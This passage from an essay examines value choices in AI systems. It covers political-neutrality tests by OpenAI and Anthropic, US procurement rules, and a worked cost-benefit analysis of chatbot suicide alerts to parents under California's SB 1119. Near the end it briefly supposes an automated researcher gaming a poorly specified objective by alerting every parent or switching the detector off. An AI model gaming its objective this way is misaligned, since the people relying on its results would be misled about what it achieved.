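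Both companies thus want their models to speak plainly about factual inputs and show restraint on value choices, which is close to the division in the decision formula. Someone still has to decide which questions are factual and which are value choices. "Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?" is a factual question on which economists disagree, and a model that treats either answer as settled favors one side even if it expresses no opinion. The companies make these decisions case by case in training, and users see only the results.

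In the United States, President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This test seems sensible because it allows a slant that the user has chosen.

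The order is less neutral in its examples. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out, and names no ideology of the right. It describes that ideology as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But how often employers discriminate without meaning to is partly a factual question, which economists study by sending out matching job applications under different names. By listing unconscious bias as ideology, the order treated a factual dispute as a dispute about values, and a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the research.

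In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Contracts for language models must require compliance with the two principles. Vendors must supply documents, such as acceptable-use rules and descriptions of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding secrets such as the model's internal parameters. It sets no test that a model must pass, so much depends on what vendors choose to measure.

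### How the companies test even-handedness

OpenAI published its method in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics and put each topic in five ways, from a charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A grading model then scored the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political feeling
- stating political opinions as the model's own
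- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to objective on neutral questions but were less objective on emotional ones, and strongly charged liberal questions affected their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and homework, so a rate across all answers understates how often political answers are biased. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, the same estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political answers.

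Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. A grading model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.1 as even-handed in 95% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The companies have since replaced most of these models.

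The figures for acknowledging the other side were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore score above 90% for even-handedness by giving each side equally one-sided answers. This is fair to the two parties but does less for the individual user, who usually asks from only one side and gets the best case for what she already believes.

These tests have other weaknesses. Both companies used their own models as graders, though Anthropic checked its results with other graders and released its method so that outsiders could repeat it. Both tests centred on American politics and measured differences in how a model treats two camps. An assumption that both camps share, such as that economic growth is good or that foreigners' interests count for less, would produce matching answers and a perfect score. Mazur's rule on shared values in the science court had the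 same weakness. When the evidence favours one side, an answer that reflects this may look uneven, while one that gives both sides equal space may score well and mislead people.

The most serious gap in the tests is that they don't measure how answers affect people. The algorithm in Green and Chen's experiment displayed an accurate percentage, with no opinion or recommendation. That output would have passed any test of neutral wording, yet people who saw it turned down far more loans than their own estimates justified.

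### Can a chatbot be neutral at all?

Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality in AI is impossible. Developers have to choose the training data, the people who rate the answers and the rules those people follow, and each choice favours some views. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because it can leave users with their existing beliefs or send them to a less careful source. Even choosing which views to mention requires a judgment about which ones are reasonable.

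They still proposed ways for developers to approximate neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it can be a matter of degree. A model can refuse, set out several reasonable positions, or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. Users can also have a choice of models with different leanings. These approximations can be compared. In another 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of answers from 24 models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant.

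A good reply to the impossibility argument is that nobody has to define perfect neutrality to say that an answer giving the costs and benefits of a bypass is more neutral than one giving only the costs. But comparing answers requires a standard, and the standard contains a value choice. If the standard is readers' impressions, "neutral" means close to the middle of local opinion. White Americans surveyed in 1830 might well have found a cautious defence of slavery balanced, and the survey would not have included enslaved people. With its exception for slavery, OpenAI recognises that the middle can be wrong. So far the companies have chosen the exceptions themselves, mostly without any procedure for users or the public to contest them.

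### Remedies and the evidence for them

One possible remedy is to record how people weigh the possible mistakes before they see the estimate. A loan officer might write down that a default is half as bad as turning away a good borrower, so she should refuse a loan only if the risk of default is above 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If the algorithm then reports a risk of 30%, she approves the loan, and if she wants to refuse it she has to explain what changed. Green and Chen left open whether any such step would prevent the effect they found, and later studies have mostly tested asking people for their own estimate or decision first instead.

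Green and Chen found that making a preliminary prediction before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved accuracy and fairness. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a similar experiment and found that deciding first can bring people's overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level, but does not necessarily help them tell when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

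Some child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, had access to a risk score that they were supposed to open only after reaching an initial assessment. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts covering 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect, only some of which went to those teams. They found just two decisions that changed because of a score, both from closing a case to looking into it. When the score conflicted with the team's assessment, workers usually explained it away, saying for instance that it relied too much on a family's past. They did not use the percentages displayed next to the score, and one worker called a 12 out of 20 "a very neutral number for me".

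The study did not compare teams that saw the score early with teams that saw it late, so the order may not explain the result. Still, it shows the danger of asking for a decision first. People then defend the decision, which protects their weights but also leads them to disregard the facts. Recording only the weights would avoid this, because an official who has written down only a ratio has no decision to defend when the estimate arrives.

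A risk score also leaves out what would happen under the alternative decision. Suppose that one defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest if released and 38% with cash bail, and another has 30% if released and 10% with bail. The first gets the higher risk score, although bail would lower his chance of rearrest by only 2 percentage points and the other's by 20. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that compare the outcomes under each decision and let users set how bad they consider each kind of mistake, including jailing someone who would not have offended. Showing the harm of acting alongside the harm of not acting might keep officials from attending only to risk. The researchers have worked out the mathematics and applied it to the Utah data, but they have not built a score for judges to use, so nobody knows how judges would respond.

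An easier option is to withhold the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show in their model that an algorithm can improve decisions by giving no recommendation in some cases, because people then stop treating its advice as the default. Albright's estimates imply that dropping a recommendation could change decisions by as much as adding one did. She also cites a study of US immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the software stopped recommending release, though its predictions changed at the same time. A city that has publicly debated its recommendation may prefer to keep it, because it reflects the values that people endorsed. Green and Chen's participants were affected without ever seeing a recommendation, so removing one does not fully solve the problem.

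The evidence favours shortening chatbots' answers over labelling them as AI-written. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Limiting the AI to human message length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points. It also removed two-thirds of the AI's claims, some of which were true and useful, so such a limit is better suited to a chatbot arguing for a cause than to one explaining a medical test.

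Presenting several framings would address selection more directly. A user who asks why the bypass is a bad idea could get the case against it, followed by the main reasons people want it. The low figures for acknowledging the other side show that this could be done much more often. But the persuasion experiments compared one-sided arguments with a neutral chat, so they cannot show whether two-sided answers leave people with the views they would reach through informed reflection.

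Green and Chen want governments to run experiments like theirs before introducing an algorithm, first with lay people and then with the officials who will use it. A chatbot developer could do the same with a few thousand volunteers. Some would estimate a policy's effects and others would choose whether to adopt it, with and without the chatbot's help. If the chatbot changed the choices more than its effect on the estimates could explain, the developer would know that its answers were changing how much weight people gave to those effects, even if a grading model had rated the wording neutral.

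## Working through one AI question: when a chatbot should alert a parent

A chatbot's developer has to decide in advance whether the chatbot should tell a parent when a teenager seems at risk of suicide. The rule will apply to millions of teenagers the developer's staff will never meet. The right rule depends on facts that are hard to measure and on values that families disagree about.

### OpenAI's alerts and the state laws

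In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the chatbot had discouraged him from turning to his family. That September the company launched alerts to parents, described in its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The alerts work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. If the software detects signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of "acute distress", OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

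OpenAI conceded that it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but said it thought alerting a parent was better than staying silent. The company made this value choice openly, but did not say how many false alarms it would accept.

A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages, and OpenAI warned that it might change substantially as its methods improved.

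California had meanwhile passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. Companion chatbots are systems that can meet a person's social needs over many conversations, which can include general products such as ChatGPT. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

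The duty to alert parents shrank on the way. The June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses, required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a "substantial risk" of any covered harm. That category included financial harm and serious invasions of privacy. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, and the operator must then do at least one of two things:

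- notify a linked parent, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child streamlined access to 988, the American crisis line, or an equivalent

An operator can therefore comply without alerting a parent to the threat, although it must notify one where practicable if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. Legislators approved two options and left the choice to the companies, though few people would guess this from a press release on the California Senate website, which lists notice to a parent among the law's requirements. The duties take effect in July 2027.

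Other states have also acted. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve that enacted such laws in 2026. Oregon's law requires chatbots to detect suicidal language and connect the user to 988, and operators to report referral data to the state health authority (Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*). New York's, signed in October, bars chatbots from encouraging children to keep secrets or to avoid asking their parents for help. That month, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering children, according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*.

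### The parts of the question

| Part | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many teenage users are at risk | Factual input, once someone has defined "at risk" | Clinical interviews with a sample of users |
| How often the software catches them, and how often it flags others by mistake | Factual input, on the same condition | Comparing the software's flags with those interviews |
| Whether alerts prevent harm | Factual input | Comparing similar teenagers whose parents did and did not get an alert |
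| Whether alerts deter teenagers from confiding | Factual input | Comparing what teenagers disclose before and after they learn about alerts |
| How many times worse a missed crisis is than a needless alert | Value choice | A decision by people whom those affected can hold to account |
| Whose claim prevails, the teenager's or the parent's, and at what age | Value choice | The same |
| Which responses and which teenagers the analysis counts | Framing choice | A published list to which those affected can add |
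| What "at risk" means | Inseparable | Clinicians and affected families working it out together |

The framing determines which teenagers can benefit. Under OpenAI's system, no alert is sent for a teenager whose parents have never linked an account, and this group may well include those whose parents pay least attention to what they do online. The framing also determines which responses are considered. SB 1119 included both the crisis line and the parent, but a chatbot could also ask the teenager which adult to tell, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. A study that compared only alerting the parent with doing nothing could not show whether letting the teenager choose worked better.

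SB 1119 treats everyone under 18 alike for alerts, except legally emancipated teenagers. Other provisions distinguish by age, such as a requirement for controls that let parents shut off access for children under 16. Research on how judgment matures can help decide where to set an age limit, but it can't settle whether a 17-year-old's wish for privacy outweighs her mother's wish to know. In OpenAI's system, the parent can decline alerts, but the teenager can do so only by ending the link.

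Fact and judgment can't be separated in the term "at risk", because any definition both describes a state of mind and marks it as serious enough for someone to step in. "Acute distress", "substantial risk" and "credible and imminent threat" would each pick out different teenagers. A boy who writes that he sometimes wishes he could disappear might count under the first but not the third. A clinician could explain what such remarks usually mean, but deciding whether he counts as at risk already reflects a view about when a family should be told.

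### One million teenagers

Suppose 1 million teenagers with linked accounts use a chatbot in a given week, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk. The software catches 90% of the at-risk teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's estimate for all users, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts the parent | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
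| Software does not | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or 11.9%, concern a teenager who is at risk. The software classifies 99% of the teenagers correctly, but most of its alerts are false because teenagers who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task with testing for a rare disease.

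The alerts are worth sending if 11.9% is above the decision threshold from the flood example, F / (F + M), where F is now the harm of a needless alert and M is the harm of a missed crisis. If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the alerts are worth sending. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and they are not. The break-even ratio is 9,985 / 1,350, or about 7.4. As with the flood, two parents can agree on the facts and want opposite rules because one puts the ratio at 20 and the other at 5.

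M has to be an average over all 1,500, and most of them would survive the week without an alert. A ratio of 5 is therefore less absurd than it will seem to some people, even though a missed crisis may end in a death. A needless alert can also do more harm than an awkward evening. It might reveal to hostile parents that their son is gay, or teach a girl who was only venting that she can't write anything down safely.

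The calculation also covers only a week. If mistakes fell on teenagers at random, about 41% of them (1 − 0.99⁵²) would have at least one needless alert sent to their parents within a year. In practice the same teenagers would probably set off the software repeatedly, so the share would be lower, but their parents would learn to ignore the alerts. Reporting the weekly error rate would therefore give quite a different impression of the system than reporting the yearly rate.

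### Measurements that could change the verdict

Better data would matter to some people and not to others. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Figure | Assumed | Someone who says 20 times would stop favouring alerts if it were | Someone who says 5 times would start favouring them if it were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of teenagers at risk | 0.15% | below 0.056% | above 0.22% |
| Share of those at risk whom the software catches | 90% | below 33% | never, even at 100% |
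| Share of others whom it wrongly flags | 1% | above 2.7% | below 0.68% |

Reducing the false alarm rate would help most. Cutting it by a third would change the mind of the 5-times parent, whereas perfect detection would not. The next priority is a better estimate of the share at risk, since a figure for users of all ages may be far off for teenagers.

OpenAI's published estimate weakly suggests that a 1% false alarm rate is too pessimistic. If the company reached 0.15% by counting the users its system flagged, the system cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 0.15% of users who were not in crisis. Suppose it flagged 1,500 users in a million and 1,000 of those flags were mistakes. A third of the flags would be right, and anyone who thinks a missed crisis is more than twice as bad as a needless alert would favor sending alerts. But in its post, OpenAI does not explain how it got from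 flags to its estimate, or give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

If human reviewers at OpenAI cleared 80% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases, parents would get 1,283 correct alerts and 1,997 needless ones, so about 39% would be correct. The break-even ratio would fall from 7.4 to 1.6. But strangers would read the private messages of 9,985 teenagers who were not at risk. If each such reading were a fifth as bad as a needless alert, the ratio would be 3.1, and the 5-times parent would still accept alerts. Whether a fifth is right is another value choice.

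There is an earlier, hidden value choice in the software. A detector of this kind usually gives each conversation a score, and somebody sets the cut-off for sending it to the reviewers. OpenAI writes that to get "useful" detection "we have to tolerate some false positives". Before anyone else sees a case, the engineer who picks the cut-off decides how many to tolerate, like the pathologists reading the rat livers. Publishing the results at several cut-offs would expose that choice.

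The definition of "at risk" can matter more than all of this. Suppose it covered only teenagers who would attempt suicide within days without help, and these were 1 in 20 of the original 1,500. The same software would send 68 correct alerts and about 10,000 needless ones, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 148. M would rise too, since each missed case would now be a suicide attempt. Someone who accepts a ratio of 20 under the broad definition cannot assume it is also acceptable under the narrow one.

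### When alerts fail or backfire

M should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented, just as the flood calculation left out the damage to kitchens. If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a needless alert but an alert averts the crisis only a quarter of the time, the effective ratio is 5, and the alerts are not worth sending. With the original figures, someone who sets the ratio at 20 needs alerts to work in at least 37% of correct cases, after subtracting the cases they make worse. If alerts avert 50% of the crises but provoke equally bad ones in 10% of cases, for instance because the parent is the reason for the teenager's despair, the net figure is 40%, just above the threshold. The exception in SB 1119 for notices that would endanger the child is meant for such families, but the operator has to recognise them from one side of a conversation.

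Deterrence is harder to see. Suppose that a correct alert averts half the crises, on top of whatever the chatbot achieves by recommending a helpline, and that the recommendation alone averts one in ten. Counting in needless alerts, with a crisis worth 20, the alerts prevent harm worth 1,350 × 0.5 × 20 = 13,500 and cause harm worth 9,985, a net gain of 3,515. Now let *d* be the share of at-risk teenagers who stop confiding in the chatbot because it might tell their parents. They lose both the alert and the helpline recommendation, so the net gain becomes

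13,500(1 − *d*) − 3,000*d* − 9,985 = 3,515 − 16,500*d*

This is negative once *d* is above about 21%. The problem would not show up in the company's statistics, because a teenager who stops confiding leaves no record. The number of flagged conversations would fall, which might look like an improvement.

The crisis line could replace the alert or supplement it. Even if nobody stopped confiding, the alert's net gain of 3,515 would be equivalent to averting about 176 crises. A one-tap connection to 988 would match that by averting a further 13% of the crises the software flags, provided that offering it to someone who does not need it does no harm. If an operator uses both, the alerts have to be justified by the crises they avert that the helpline would not.

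A company will struggle to weigh these errors evenly because outsiders notice some far more than others. Raine's death led to a lawsuit and a statute. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told the Canadian police. Cases like these make it risky for a company to stay silent. A girl who never confides in anyone again after a needless alert to her parent is unlikely to sue. Kentucky's judges faced a similar imbalance when deciding whether to release defendants, and their decisions changed once they could share the blame with a recommendation.

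### What AI could research

AI could do much of the work on the factual inputs. It can read more conversations than any team of clinicians, test a detector on thousands of invented cases, and search for groups of teenagers for whom the detector works less well, such as those who write in slang or in a second language. It could also help measure the effects of alerts. Teenagers who score just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, so comparing the two groups would show what the alert itself does, without withholding alerts for an experiment. To study deterrence, researchers could compare teenagers' behavior before and after July 2027, when SB 1119 starts requiring operators to tell linked teenagers that a parent may hear about risks.

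Both studies need information from outside the chat, such as hospital visits or interviews with teenagers who stopped using the product, and consent to collect it. The laws will provide little of this information. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but according to Built In, legislators removed a requirement to report how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts. The state therefore won't know how many teenagers needed a referral.

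Research faces a harder limit when nobody has agreed what counts as success. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers (AI systems that do safety research), people specified the target failures in advance. A researcher with a specified failure, whether human or AI, can change something and check whether the failure becomes rarer, but "good alerts" doesn't specify a failure to measure. An automated researcher told to minimise missed crises would do best by alerting every parent, which misses nobody and sends 998,500 needless alerts. One told to maximise the share of teenagers it classifies correctly could switch the software off and be right about 99.85% of them, slightly better than the detector in the example.

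If people decide how many needless alerts are as bad as one missed crisis, a researcher can use the target. With a ratio of 20, the researcher could minimise 20 times the missed crises plus the needless alerts, and a reader could check the result and rerun it with 5. The researcher could also map the best achievable combinations of the two errors before anybody picks a ratio, as the MIT researchers did for donor lungs. But the researcher cannot get the ratio from the data, or a definition of "at risk" that clinicians and families would accept. Experts do not share a single standard either. OpenAI reports that when clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, and they were judging the replies, not who was in danger.

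### Public input on the rules

OpenAI says its parental controls draw on input from experts, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and advocacy groups including Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The attorneys general answer to voters. The list doesn't include teenagers or parents themselves, although the advocacy groups may have spoken for some of them.

Companies have also asked the public about their models' behaviour more generally. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own list, and the company trained an experimental model on the public's version. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions, compared their views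 with its Model Spec, and changed some passages. Both exercises gave the companies new information, but the companies chose the participants and the questions and decided what to adopt, so the exercises were much closer to surveys than to public endorsement.

Early in 2026 OpenAI sought the greater authority of a direct vote, joining Common Sense Media to propose a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. In an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to the way it came about. The sponsors halted the effort. The critics' concern about who writes the measure applies to any referendum, because the drafters choose the framing and voters can only accept or reject the package.

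SB 1119 then went through the ordinary legislative process. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists committee hearings in April, June and July, and the duty to alert parents changed a great deal between the July hearing and the final vote. This process is the closest thing to public endorsement in this case, since the text is public and voters can remove the legislators. But the people whose conversations are at stake are too young to vote, and the legislators left the main value choice, between telling the parent and offering the helpline, to operators.

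The law does require companies, from 2028, to test with representative samples of children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. The same participants could also consider the rule itself, for example whether they would accept seven families getting a false alarm for each teenager correctly reported. Unlike the respondents to the lung survey, they should see the evidence on outcomes first. The legislature could then adopt a figure, or reject the participants' view and explain why.

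### The case for keeping people in charge

Suppose people let an AI choose the rule instead of going through this process. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider a similar choice for science in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so that their conclusions will still hold as models improve. They argue that people may delegate a research task to AI if two conditions are met. First, the scientific community must keep the ability and skills to explain, defend and contest the results. Second, accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

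The first condition would allow a detector that worked for reasons nobody understood. Heidari and Mohseni allow doctors to use a treatment that has passed its trials while researchers work out why it succeeds, as happened with general anaesthesia, provided the scientific record labels it as verified but not yet understood. This is harder to accept for a detector, because a patient can benefit from an unexplained drug, but a girl who wants to dispute an alert has no reasoning to challenge if nobody can tell her what prompted it.

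The second condition covers the ratio and the definition of "at risk". Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if an AI could perfectly predict what people value, its prediction would not settle the matter, because people form their values partly by deliberating and a decision gets its authority from that process. Similarly, if an AI could predict the winner of an election with certainty, announcing the name would still not replace the vote. They think AI can make many routine choices without a public debate on every detail, as long as people set the standards, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and keep real power to reject them.

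Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, reached a related conclusion in 2020. He argued that because people disagree about morality, AI designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, quote a later warning by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that aligning AI with one moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". Steingrüber and Baum explain that if everyone were certain of the correct rule, its correctness would justify imposing it. Since nobody is certain, there is a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill by giving those affected a say.

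Steingrüber and Baum are not sure it can be filled this way. The argument works only if an AI's rules coerce people, which is doubtful if someone who dislikes them can use another product. Parent alerts meet this condition better than most rules do, because the message goes out whether or not the teenager agrees. Steingrüber and Baum also doubt the claim that large groups get values right more often than experts. That claim usually relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 74% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 26%. Voters also influence each other, and the theorem assumes there is a right answer to find, which is part of what people dispute.

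They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by having the public list the relevant reasons and experts add any that are missing. For alerts, teenagers might raise the fear of being outed to their parents, and clinicians might add that a frank talk with a parent sometimes ends a crisis. Someone would still have to decide how much each reason counts.

### Could AI become better at value judgments?

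The opposing case starts from how badly people make these choices now. OpenAI chose its rule while it had a lawsuit pending, and a legislature that teenagers cannot vote for left the main choice open. Heidari and Mohseni concede a similar point about science, where researchers and funders choose most questions with little input from those affected. An AI could interview 100,000 teenagers and parents, point out where their answers contradict each other, and work out what they would think if they knew how alerts turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The argument requires only that an AI would do better than the present arrangement.

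There is some evidence that people already rate AI's moral advice highly. In a 2025 study by the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans judged advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o to be slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times*' ethics columnist.

Matt Prewitt of the RadicalxChange Foundation would not accept that as evidence of better judgment. In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (2024), he agrees that human value judgments are fallible, so an AI could surpass them without being perfect, but he argues that nobody could ever know it had. Asking ordinary people to rate the AI begs the question, since their fallibility was the reason for consulting it, and asking philosophers begs it in another way. Chess players can trust an engine because it wins games, but there is no agreed way to score value judgments. He also expects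 tests based on agreement with people to mislead. If people start deferring to AI, their opinions will move towards its predictions, and its score will rise without its judgment improving. The experiments in which chatbots shifted people's moral judgments suggest this could happen.

Prewitt is right about overall scores, but he goes too far in concluding that no test of value judgment deserves to be taken seriously, because some faults in a value judgment can be checked. A parent who calls a needless alert trivial but is furious when she gets one has misjudged something, and an AI that had predicted her reaction would have shown her a fact about her own values. An AI might also notice that a proposed rule ignores teenagers in foster care. Such improvements matter even if nobody can rank whole sets of values from better to worse. But they don't settle the final weighing, because two parents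 with consistent, well-informed views can still disagree about 5 and 20.

The argument for human direction therefore does not depend on people being wiser than AI. Heidari and Mohseni say that if people could verify that an AI shared their aims, one reason for human checks would weaken, but a society would still have a claim to decide for itself. I think this second reason is the stronger one for alerts. A family that receives a needless alert can demand reasons from a legislator and vote against her, but it can do neither with a model. But a teenager cannot vote, and if an AI represented her interests better than the legislature did, that would be a good reason to require legislators to respond to its proposal.
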